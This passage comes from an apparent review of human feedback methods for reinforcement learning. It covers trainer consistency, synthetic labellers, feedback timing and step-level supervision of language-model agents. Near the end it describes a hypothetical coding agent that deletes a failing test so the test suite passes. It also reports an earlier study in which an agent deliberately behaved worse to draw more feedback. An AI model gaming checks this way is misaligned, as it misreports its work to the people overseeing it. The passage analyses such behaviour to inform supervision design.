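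Lyu and colleagues then built a tool that marks key moments such as collisions, displays unusual measurements, and starts with pairs that differ clearly so that people can settle on their criteria. It also occasionally repeats an earlier question and suggests a break if the answer has changed. They tested it with 42 people, half of whom used a plain interface instead. Everyone judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

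| | Plain interface | Tool with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated question | 79% | 89% |
| Total time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Time per answer | 12 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Mental load (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, but those in load and confidence were not. People in the plain group were less reliable but didn't feel much less sure of themselves. If every answer has the same independent chance of being a slip and there are no ties, agreement of 79 per cent corresponds to slips in about 12 per cent of answers, and agreement of 89 per cent to about 6 per cent.

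Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, though. A trainer who never notices the puddle can give the same wrong answer every time, and a tool that highlights certain measurements may lead every trainer to focus on them. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the highlights, the order of the pairs or the reminders made the difference.

### No direct contest between actions and trajectories

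None of these studies had the same people compare both actions and trajectories. In one of the closest experiments, from 2018, Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh had people train two agents. The participants didn't know that both agents used the same learning algorithm. They told one agent whether it was doing well or badly (critique) and told the other what to do next (advice). They found the agent that took advice less frustrating and thought it more intelligent. This suggests that people prefer directing an agent's next action to only judging its last one. But the result may not apply to action comparisons, where the system proposes both options.

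Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload with that of 12 other people who had corrected a robot by physically guiding its arm. On a scale where higher means harder, physical demand was 3.8 for comparing trajectories and 31.7 for guiding the arm. The rest of the workload, 20.1 and 22.7, did not differ significantly, so the study gives no good evidence that comparing trajectories takes less mental effort.

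These studies do support the narrower conclusion that, within a single format, better questions and displays can considerably change the workload, the learned reward and the consistency of the answers. Comparing a polished interface for trajectories with a crude one for actions would therefore be a poor test of the formats. A fair test would use well-chosen questions for both formats, have the same people use each in a random order, and measure total time, workload and the resulting policy. Counting answers per minute would favour action comparisons, because each one covers much less behaviour than a trajectory comparison.

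### Do people answer like simulated trainers?

Many experiments on comparisons replace the human trainer with a program. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, checked this practice with 2,033 people. The tasks were to teach a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk or run. Each task had ten rounds of 200 pairs. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer counted.

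In the table, a score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. The middle column covers a short period of training after a single round of questions on identical pairs, and the last column covers the long training period after the final round.

| Task | Majority agreed with the program, first round | Score after one round: people / program | Score after the final round: people / program |
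|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

At first, the agent learned better from people than from the program, even though the two often disagreed. Much of the disagreement came from ties. When both figures are flailing on the ground, people tend to say that neither is better, while the program picks the one with slightly more reward. Metcalf and colleagues think people did better early on because they called these cases ties.

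By the end, the program was ahead on every task. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to people struggling to tell clips apart once both resemble the goal. That explanation doesn't fully fit their data, because people agreed with each other more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. Perhaps people increasingly agreed on something other than the official reward. For example, the figure that people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once, and this may have looked fine to them.

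Filtering pairs by agreement also works poorly. After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on only the 100 pairs with the most agreement. For walking, the score was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random and 0.49 for the 100 pairs with the least agreement. The high-agreement result fits the mathematics of lopsided comparisons. When everyone agrees, the gap between the two options is often large, and the answer gives little information about its size.

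Simulated trainers are therefore reasonable for comparing methods early in training, but they probably overstate how good the final behaviour would be with human trainers. The study covers only one simulated body and one learning method, so the size of the gap for others is unknown.

### When two clips look alike

Under the Bradley–Terry model, random errors do little harm when two options are almost equally good, because a nearly even split in the answers correctly shows that the gap is small. Real trainers cause more trouble when they can't see a difference that matters and choose based on one that doesn't, such as smoother camera movement, because those answers still look like evidence about the task.

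Comparing groups of clips can reduce the random part of the error. If the trainer's impression of each clip is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and one clip is better by 1, the trainer picks the wrong clip 24 per cent of the time. If the trainer compares the averages of two groups of four, with the same gap between them, the errors partly cancel and the figure falls to 8 per cent. Kompatscher and colleagues say this is why their simulated trainers made slightly fewer mistakes with groups. Averaging helps in this way only if the errors are independent, and a trainer who misjudges one clip may misjudge all the similar ones in its group.

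The workshop paper *Comparing Comparisons* proposes a different remedy, the distinguishability query. The trainer sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to compare, and then compares only the trajectories in that pair. The trainer doesn't have to judge the harder pair, and the choice between pairs gives some information about how strong the trainer's preferences are.

On the wet floor, the first pair compares the wet route with the 6-step dry route, and the second compares the 6-step and 7-step dry routes. If the puddle's penalty equals $c$ steps, the first gap is $c - 2$, because the dry route takes two extra steps, and the second gap is 1. A trainer who prefers the 6-step dry route in the first pair reveals only that $c > 2$. If the trainer also finds the first pair easier to judge than the second, then $c - 2 > 1$, so the penalty is more than 3 steps.

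People have to watch more, since the four clips last 23 steps in total, compared with 10 for the first pair alone. The paper reports faster learning on standard benchmarks. It predicts a lower mental load but doesn't measure it. An easy comparison also doesn't always mean a large gap between two runs, since they can be easy to compare because they are short or because the camera angle is good.

### Correct answers that teach the wrong lesson

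A reward model can be wrong even if the trainer answers every question correctly. Suppose every puddle in the recorded clips has a yellow warning sign beside it. A model that penalises the sign instead of the water will predict every answer correctly, including answers to new questions about similar clips, and so get a perfect test score. But the robot will then drive through a puddle that has no sign and take a detour around a sign on a dry floor.

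Researchers call this causal confusion. In 2023 experiments, Jeremy Tien and co-workers found that thousands of comparisons did not prevent it. Their reward models predicted preferences in held-out comparisons almost perfectly, but policies trained on them did badly. Training pushed the policies towards unfamiliar situations in which the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features, errors in the answers and missing information about the state made the problem worse.

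More answers of the same kind don't help, because the sign and the water still appear together. The designer needs clips that show one without the other, such as a clip of a dry floor with a sign. Tung and colleagues' method of altering the map can produce such scenes if the designer has listed the water and the sign as separate features. It also helps to test the trained policy in new surroundings instead of relying on the model's accuracy on old clips.

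Comparing actions removes some of these coincidences. Both actions start in the same state, so the lighting or wall colour can't explain why one is better. But if there is a sign at the entrance to the wet corridor, only one turn leads to it, and a policy can learn to avoid the sign just as a reward model can.

### How often do people fail to look ahead?

The main worry about action comparisons is that trainers misjudge consequences they can't see. None of the studies described here measured how often they do so when choosing between two actions. The closest figures come from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery experiments, where people without special instructions or training chose the segment with the lower regret between 56 and 73 per cent of the time. Regret depends on what an optimal driver could still achieve after the segment, so these figures partly measure foresight. However,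 participants were stating a preference and may have cared about something other than the optimal route.

Trainers in Warnell and colleagues' study waited for the bowling pins to fall before scoring a throw, which is also indirect evidence that people avoid relying on predictions when they can.

Errors from failing to foresee an action's consequences are more harmful than random slips, because a majority vote doesn't correct them when most trainers make the same error. If 50 trainers vote on which turn is better and each has an independent 12 per cent chance of picking the wrong one, the majority will almost never be wrong. But if none of them knows that the floor is wet, and each therefore picks the wrong turn 88 per cent of the time, the majority will almost always be wrong.

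A designer could test how delayed consequences affect people's choices in a maze small enough for a computer to calculate every Q-value. People would choose between two actions whose consequences arrive after one, three or ten steps, with the same difference in value each time. If errors increased with the delay, the designer would learn how far ahead trainers can judge reliably, and how long clips need to be when consequences arrive later than that.

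## Who should decide when feedback is given?

Even a trainer who is good at predicting the consequences of actions has to be watching at the right moment. An agent may act ten times a second for hours, and most of its actions need no comment. The trainer can watch and decide when to comment, the agent can request feedback, or feedback can follow a fixed schedule. This choice determines how much attention the trainer needs to give and which states the feedback covers.

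### Attention and coverage

*Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2013) reviews how earlier projects timed their teaching. Teaching at a fixed rhythm gives steady support but doesn't account for whether the teacher is free or the robot is stuck. Teaching only at the start gives the robot some basic competence, but the robot may struggle if its surroundings change later. A teacher who chooses when to help can wait until the robot needs it, but has to monitor the robot for errors. Nguyen and Oudeyer think the robot benefits most when it requests help itself, because help arrives when it is needed and nobody has to monitor the robot.

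That only works if the learner knows when it needs help. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps, of which 200 are mistakes, and that half of its mistakes happen when it is unsure of itself. With these invented numbers, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Steps the trainer looks at | Mistakes among them | Looks per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer watches everything | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
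| Schedule picks 1 step in 100 at random | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Robot asks at its 500 least certain steps | 500 | 100 | 5 |

A trainer who watches every step needs as many looks to find each mistake as one who checks at random, and saves effort only on answering, by staying silent 9,800 times. Random checks find few mistakes, but they also cover steps that went well, so they give a fair estimate of how often the robot goes wrong. Letting the robot ask for feedback is ten times as efficient in this example, but the trainer misses the 100 mistakes that the robot made with confidence. Christiano and colleagues' system requests feedback where its reward models disagree, so it also misses mistakes when all the models are wrong in the same way. Frye and Feige's agent pauses less often in familiar surroundings, so the trainer can miss mistakes there if the agent has learned something false.

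Answering at random moments also takes broader knowledge than performing the task well. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019), one simulated robot advised another on cleaning a table, usually with a 25 per cent chance of advice at each step. One adviser had earned the most reward and nearly always took the shortest way through the task, but it had never been in some of the states a beginner might reach. Learners did better with another adviser, which had earned less reward but had practised two different ways of doing the task about equally.

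### What volunteered feedback leaves out

A trainer who steps in at mistakes gives very useful answers. Suppose the robot passes the fork 100 times and takes the wet turn 20 times. A trainer who corrects each wet turn gives 20 answers, each telling the robot to change something. A trainer who had to answer every time would give 80 more, mostly confirming what the robot already does.

But those 20 answers are a biased sample. Anyone who looked only at the corrections would conclude that the robot always goes wrong at the fork. This bias affects comparisons less than scores, because "dry rather than wet" is true however often the robot goes wrong. If the trainer had given 20 bad marks instead, a network trained on them might predict a bad mark for anything the robot does there.

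The missing 80 cases matter for comparisons too. The same network weights control the robot everywhere, so an update that fixes its choice at the fork can make it choose wrongly at another junction where it had been right. The data contain no answer about that junction, so the loss doesn't penalize the new error, and the trainer has to wait for the robot to make it before correcting it. Faults too small to be worth interrupting for never enter the data.

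A cautious trainer who takes over well before a crash keeps the agent out of the most dangerous states, so the agent gets no examples of what to do in them. The agent may still reach those states once it is on its own.

### What silence can mean

Whether these gaps can be filled by treating silence as approval depends on the trainer. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had people teach simple behaviours to a virtual agent by rewarding its actions, punishing them or doing neither. They classified 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the incorrect ones.

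| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a mistake | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

More than half of the sessions were reward-focused, so silence usually followed mistakes. Treating silence as approval would have been correct for only six sessions. Volunteered scores can therefore leave out mistakes, whereas volunteered corrections leave out good actions.

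Loftin and colleagues turn this into a probability model. The trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$. After an action that seems correct, the trainer stays silent with probability $\mu^+$, and after one that seems wrong, with probability $\mu^-$. The chance of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

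Suppose the trainer misjudges 5 per cent of actions, and the agent starts out thinking that its action is as likely to be right as wrong. A reward-focused trainer who stays silent after 10 per cent of the actions they judge correct ($\mu^+ = 0.1$) and 90 per cent of those they judge wrong ($\mu^- = 0.9$) will be silent after 14 per cent of the actions that are actually correct and 86 per cent of those that are actually wrong. After a silence, the agent should therefore put the chance that it acted correctly at 14 per cent. With a punishment-focused trainer, for whom the two $\mu$ values are swapped, the chance is 86 per cent. With a balanced trainer, silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions, so it gives the agent no information. An explicit reward would raise the chance to 95 per cent, so silence from a trainer known to be reward-focused or punishment-focused is nearly as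 informative as explicit feedback.

Loftin and colleagues built one algorithm that is given the trainer's strategy beforehand and another that infers it during training. In their user studies, these algorithms needed less feedback than algorithms that treat feedback as a numerical reward.

Their model assumes that the trainer is watching. If the reward-focused trainer looks away half the time, silence follows 57 per cent of correct actions and 93 per cent of wrong ones, so after silence the agent should estimate a 38 per cent chance that its action was correct, instead of 14 per cent. Treating silence as approval makes more sense when the trainer has clear instructions to watch and step in whenever something looks wrong.

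### Spending a limited amount of advice

Trainers run out of patience, so it matters when they give feedback. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied this with programs as both teacher and student. The teacher had already learned a game and could tell the student which action to take, but only a fixed number of times. The student took the advised action and learned from the game's reward as usual.

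They tested four ways to spend the budget:

- Early advising uses it up in the first states the student meets.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters.
- Mistake correcting also requires the student to announce its intended action, and the teacher speaks only if that action is wrong.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's guess at what the student will do.

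The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions, by the teacher's Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the two turns are the robot's only options at the fork, the importance is 2. In a state where every action leads to the same return, the importance is 0 and advice would be wasted.

In Pac-Man, the teacher had a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Some students used a crude set of features and could reach about 2,600 points, while others used better features and could reach about 3,800. When teacher and student used the same features, early advising helped the weaker students a lot but gave the stronger ones no significant benefit over learning alone. Mistake correcting beat importance advising for both groups. With the stronger students, mistake correcting also took the longest to use up its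 budget, about 100 games compared with 20 for importance advising.

Predictive advising was nearly as good when the teacher could guess the student's moves. The teacher guessed correctly 79 to 86 per cent of the time when the teacher and student had the same features. When a stronger teacher had to predict a weaker student, accuracy fell to 61 per cent, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In a second task, driving a car out of a valley, the teacher guessed correctly about half the time, and predictive advising lost its advantage.

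A person has no table of Q-values, so these results show what good timing could achieve rather than what people do. The rules are also fixed in advance, whereas *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) studied teachers that learn when to give their limited advice. The paper also found that judging a teacher's advice requires looking at the variability of the teacher's scores as well as their average.

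### One takeover, several comparisons

Correcting an agent's mistakes works best if the trainer knows what the agent is about to do. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows the trainer this information on a screen. In the main experiment, a person supervises a simulated car in heavy traffic. Once a second, the system forecasts the car's path over the next ten steps and draws it as a row of dots. If the path leads to a collision or off the road, the person takes over with a gamepad.

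At each step under human control, the method does the following:

1. It records the state $s$ and the trainer's action $a_h$ as an example to imitate.
2. It draws the action $a_n$ that the agent would have taken in $s$.
3. It forecasts the states $\tilde s_1, \dots, \tilde s_L$ that the car would have reached by repeating $a_n$.
4. It records a preference for $a_h$ over $a_n$ in $s$ and in each of the $L$ forecast states.

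With $L = 4$, each step under the trainer's control yields five action comparisons, four of them in states that the car never entered. These four give the agent data about the danger that the trainer steered away from, which cautious takeovers would otherwise leave out.

The policy $\pi$ is trained on both kinds of record:

$$\mathrm{loss}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \mathrm{logistic}\big(\beta \ln \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \ln \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(a_h \mid s)\big]$$

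The first average is over the comparisons, where $\tilde s$ stands for the current or a forecast state. It has the same form as the preference formula in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. The second average is over the states where the trainer was in control, and it rewards plain imitation. Cai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the first part keeps pushing the policy towards the trainer's action even when the policy already strongly favours it. If the policy makes the trainer's action 100 times as likely as the agent's, the predicted chance that the trainer prefers it is still only 61 per cent.

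#### How far ahead to copy

Copying assumes that the trainer's action would still be better a few steps later. Suppose the car is heading straight for a parked lorry and the trainer steers left. A moment later, steering left is still better than going straight. Much further along the forecast, steering left may come too late or put the car into oncoming traffic.

Cai and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how far the agent's expected return $J(\pi_n)$ can fall short of the trainer's, $J(\pi_h)$. For small $\beta$, and leaving out constants,

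$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error. The term $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from the states that the agent visits on its own, and $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the copied pairs differ from the actions that the trainer and the agent would have chosen in those states. A larger $L$ adds states from the agent's future, which lowers $\delta_{\text{dist}}$, but makes the copied actions less appropriate, which raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$.

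The bound doesn't give the best $L$, so the designer has to find it by trial. In the driving task, success rose as $L$ went from 2 to 4 and fell at larger values. The selection bias remains even at the best $L$. All the comparisons come from stretches where the trainer saw trouble, so an agent that mostly drives well spends most of its time in states that the comparisons don't cover.

#### Results with human drivers

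Five students with driving licences and gaming experience took part. The table shows how often the trained cars reached their destination on new roads without help. Each interactive method had 10,000 steps of training.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steps under human control | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | Trainer | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Trainer | 4,900 | 46% |
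| Thrifty-DAgger | Agent | 3,200 | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Agent | 3,800 | 36% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Trainer | 5,200 | 23% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Trainer | 6,900 | 1% |

The human drivers themselves succeeded 95 per cent of the time. An agent that only imitated 20,000 recorded steps of their driving never succeeded.

These figures don't show whether the trainer or the agent should choose when feedback is given. Methods in which the trainer chooses span the whole range from 1 to 76 per cent, so what an algorithm does with a takeover matters at least as much as who starts it. A repeat of the experiment with a program as the trainer supports this. The program took over under the same conditions for the new method and for Proxy Value Propagation, the best earlier method in which the trainer chooses. The new method reached 80 per cent after 6,000 steps, 1,200 of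 them under the program's control. Proxy Value Propagation reached 56 per cent after 10,000 steps, with 2,500 under the program's control.

The program also made it possible to remove parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 81% |
| Imitation loss only | 42% |
| Imitation of the trainer's action in forecast states, without comparisons | 36% |
| Preference loss only | 4% |

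The preference loss alone is nearly useless. Cai and colleagues explain that imitation keeps the policy from straying too far from what the trainer demonstrated. This fits the weakness of pairwise comparisons when there are infinitely many possible actions, as with steering and acceleration. The third row shows why the forecast states need comparisons rather than imitation. The trainer's action is probably better there than the agent's, but it is often not the right action, so imitating it does harm.

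In simulated robot-arm tasks, again with a program as the trainer, the method wiped a table successfully 80 per cent of the time after 200 controlled steps, while Proxy Value Propagation reached 58 per cent after 2,300. When the arm had to place a metal ring over a peg, the new method succeeded more often (51 versus 35 per cent) but needed almost as many controlled steps (48,000 versus 49,000). Forecasts don't have to be exact, since a simple physical model of the car that treated all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well as the full simulator. However, the method assumes that the trainer always knows the right action, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a physical robot.

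### Asking for attention before asking for advice

The number of steps under human control does not fully measure the drivers' effort. They controlled the car for 2,900 steps, but they also had to watch the other 7,100 in case something went wrong. Drawing the forecast probably makes watching easier, since the driver no longer has to imagine where the car is heading, but Cai and colleagues did not measure the strain of watching.

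In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues measured the teacher's attention separately from the advice given, using the number of states the teacher has to look at and how long the teaching lasts. Which measure matters depends on the setting. A person in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey anyway, so the aim is to interrupt them rarely, whereas an expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot would rather finish early.

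They first compared rules for teachers with rules for students in Pac-Man, again with programs in both roles. The students could ask for help in three kinds of state:

- important ones, where the student's own Q-values for the available actions are far apart
- uncertain ones, where those Q-values are close together
- unfamiliar ones, which are unlike any state the student has visited

The first two rules use the same number in opposite ways, and both depend on estimates that may be wrong. Suppose the robot wrongly estimates that the floor is dry, so its Q-values at the fork are +1 for the short route and −1 for the long one. The gap is 2, so a robot that asks for feedback only when the gap is below 1 is confident enough not to ask, and it drives into the puddle.

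The teacher was better at choosing when to give feedback. After 200 games, students whose teacher corrected important mistakes averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best rule. But their teacher had to watch for about 90 games before it used up its advice. A teacher that corrected every mistake from the start used up its advice after about 10 games, though its students learned less.

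Amir and colleagues then divided the decision between the student and the teacher. The student asks for attention under one of its own rules, and the teacher looks and decides whether the state deserves advice. Once the teacher starts advising, they keep watching until the student is back on course, which avoids switching back and forth between tasks. The student learned similarly to how it did under constant monitoring, with less of the teacher's attention. The student's poor judgement does less harm here because an unnecessary request uses up only a glance from the teacher, not a piece of advice. The teacher can still miss a mistake if the student has no doubts about it.

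### How early and how often?

If feedback follows a schedule, the designer has to choose when it starts and how much to give. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), ten volunteers trained agents in a tiny Pac-Man maze. They gave feedback on only about 1 per cent of the steps, either mainly early, at regular intervals, or mainly late. Early feedback was far more efficient than either alternative. Even with this little feedback, one training run took 1 to 1.5 hours.

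*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020) used an even simpler schedule. A simulated robot arm that had to sort objects by colour and shape first made 900 random moves. An adviser then chose its next 100 moves, and the arm learned alone after that. Whether the adviser was a person or a trained program, the arm completed the task sooner and made fewer mistakes than an arm without advice. Moreira and colleagues also warn against giving too much advice, because the learner then never learns about the alternatives.

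Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tried to explain why different earlier studies had recommended high, medium and low feedback frequencies. They trained simulated robot arms to reach for targets. After each move, there was a fixed probability that a program would check whether the hand had moved away from the target. If it had, the arm undid the move and tried another. The table compares arms trained with feedback to arms trained without it.

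| Arm | Effect early in training | Effect on the best result reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small robot, 2 joints | Every frequency helped | High frequencies helped most |
| Small robot, 4 joints | The highest frequency helped most | The highest frequencies did slight harm |
| Industrial arm, 2 joints | High frequencies did harm | Most frequencies helped a little |
| Industrial arm, 4 joints | Medium frequencies helped, the highest did harm | No frequency helped |
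| Industrial arm, 7 joints | Low and medium frequencies helped, high ones did harm | Every frequency helped, medium ones most |

On the small four-joint robot, feedback on 99 per cent of moves cut the failure rate by about 50 percentage points early on, but left it 3 points higher by the end. On the seven-joint arm, the same frequency delayed learning so much that, at one stage, the failure rate was 81 points higher than without feedback.

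Harnack and colleagues suspect that constant correction makes the task too easy, because an arm that is rarely allowed to move away from the target doesn't learn to recover on its own. They suggest starting with a feedback frequency at which an untrained agent fails 78 to 95 per cent as often as it does without help. They also found that changing the frequency during training can work better than keeping it fixed. The two-joint industrial arm did best over the whole training run when it started with no feedback, then had half its moves checked, and finally nearly all of them.

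That last schedule is the reverse of what Yu and colleagues recommend. Their volunteers indicated good actions, whereas the program only vetoed bad moves. The experiments also differ in the amount of feedback, from 1 per cent of steps to 99. A little early advice can greatly reduce an agent's aimless exploration, while a veto on nearly every early move can leave it with too little experience of its own errors. A designer would need to test either experiment's feedback frequency before relying on it for a new task.

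### Why trainers fall silent

People don't give feedback at a steady rate unless the system makes them. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, report that in several studies of TAMER, trainers gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later on. They describe an earlier experiment in which the agent deliberately behaved worse whenever its trainer's feedback declined. This drew more feedback, but the agents ultimately performed worse. Telling trainers how their agent ranked against other people's produced both more feedback and better agents. In a study with 561 museum visitors, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues also tried to read approval from people's faces so that they wouldn't have to press buttons. Only key presses trained the visitors' agents, but a later simulation suggested that an agent could learn from the expressions alone.

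The decline may be due to tiredness. It may also occur because trainers stop praising the best action once it has become a habit, as MacGlashan and colleagues' account of scores as advantages implies. Training can stop if the trainer is satisfied, but if the trainer is tired or bored, the agent may still be repeating faults that the trainer no longer points out.

The decline in feedback also skews the data towards the agent's clumsy early behaviour, so a model fitted to that data has few examples of the finer choices that a nearly competent agent faces. Asking the trainer a few questions at random times late in training would help with both problems, because the trainer has to look before answering, and the answers would show whether the silence meant approval.

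## Do the same trade-offs hold for language-model agents?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model agent also uses tools. It writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code, and another program runs the command and adds the result to the text. The actions of such an agent have no natural size, so the designer has to decide how much text counts as one action.

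| Unit treated as an action | State in which the model chooses it | Question for the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Token | All the text so far | Which word should come next? |
| Reasoning step, often one line of a solution | The problem and the earlier steps | Is this step right? |
| Tool call | The request, the earlier calls and their results | Which command should the agent run now? |
| Whole reply | The user's message and any earlier conversation | Which reply is better? |

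When a trainer compares two replies to a single message, each reply is both an action and a complete trajectory, so an action comparison and a trajectory comparison are the same. The choice of format matters only for tasks with several steps.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that fails one of its tests. It runs the tests, opens the faulty file, deletes the failing test and reruns the tests, which all pass. In a second run, it takes the same first two steps but then fixes the fault, and all the tests pass. A trainer can compare the two complete runs or the two actions at step 3. A trainer who looks only at the final test results can't tell the runs apart.

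### Marking the steps of a calculation

Researchers first studied this choice on mathematics problems. They use "outcome supervision" for feedback on the final answer and "process supervision" for feedback on the individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and treated each line of a solution as an action.

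For process supervision, people saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a step that contained incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, so judgements of 1,560 solutions produced 9,856 step labels. The work required some skill, and only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test. The researchers later discarded the answers of 4 of those 21 people because their answers disagreed too often with those of others. Outcome supervision needed only the correct final answer to each problem, and every step of a solution received the same label.

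Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of label. They then sampled 96 solutions to each test problem from the policy and picked one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. The last column of the table shows how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

| What the policy learned from | How the system picked a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
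|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Solutions written by people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Solutions written by people | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Solutions written by people | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising only the final answers led to about as many right answers as supervising each reasoning step, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. In one solution, the model wrote that there are two days in a day and still got the right number of face masks.

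Surprisingly, the outcome-trained reward model matched the human step labels more often (85 per cent of the time) than the outcome labels it was trained on (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They also warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In coding, a wrong step such as deleting a failing test can lead to a passing result.

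The small differences in the table mean little. The last column is based on 200 solutions per method, and people often disagreed about which contained a mistake. The step-trained reward model also started as a copy of the outcome-trained one, because there were too few step labels to train it from scratch.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for process supervision. They collected 800,000 step labels from people on the MATH competition problems. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution to 78 per cent of the test problems, compared with 72 per cent for one trained on outcomes. They had about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues, used harder problems and had a stronger language model. Any of these differences could explain the different result. They also found that the labels were more useful when the system chose which solutions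 people labelled.

In both studies, people scored single steps instead of comparing alternatives. Their scores had a more stable baseline than the dog trainers' scores, because a line of arithmetic is right or wrong however good the model has become. But the rule about the first mistake means that each label depends on every step so far, not just the latest one. If the wet-floor robot turned into the wet corridor, the rule would mark the turn and the three steps after it as wrong, even though those three steps have an advantage of 0.

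Correctness is also harder to define outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an agent's action is often not clearly right or wrong, so designers have to estimate its correctness from what happens later. A web search, for instance, may be sensible even if it finds nothing.

### Two continuations of the same beginning

A step-level preference pair supplies the alternative that a score lacks. It consists of two possible next steps after the same beginning, or prefix, and a label for the better one. This is an action comparison, and it is easier to set up for a language model than for a robot, because a language-model agent's state is largely text. A program can copy the log up to step 2 and have the model write a different step 3. (This doesn't work if the agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file.)

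Many methods train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023. Like contrastive preference learning, it fits the policy to the answers without a separate reward model. For a message $x$ with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\ln \mathrm{logistic}\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

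where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each fraction measures how much more likely a reply has become since then. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the frozen copy, because a smaller change is enough to fit the answers.

The step-level loss has the same form, with a single step in place of the reply:

$$-\ln \mathrm{logistic}\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+ \mid s_t)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a_t^- \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^- \mid s_t)}\right)$$

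Here $s_t$ contains the request and everything the agent has done and seen before step $t$. For a complete run $\tau$, the logarithm of the fraction is a sum over the steps:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The tools' responses drop out of the loss for whole runs because their probabilities don't depend on the policy. The loss therefore pushes up the probability of every action in the winning run and pushes down the probability of every action in the losing one, giving each action equal weight.

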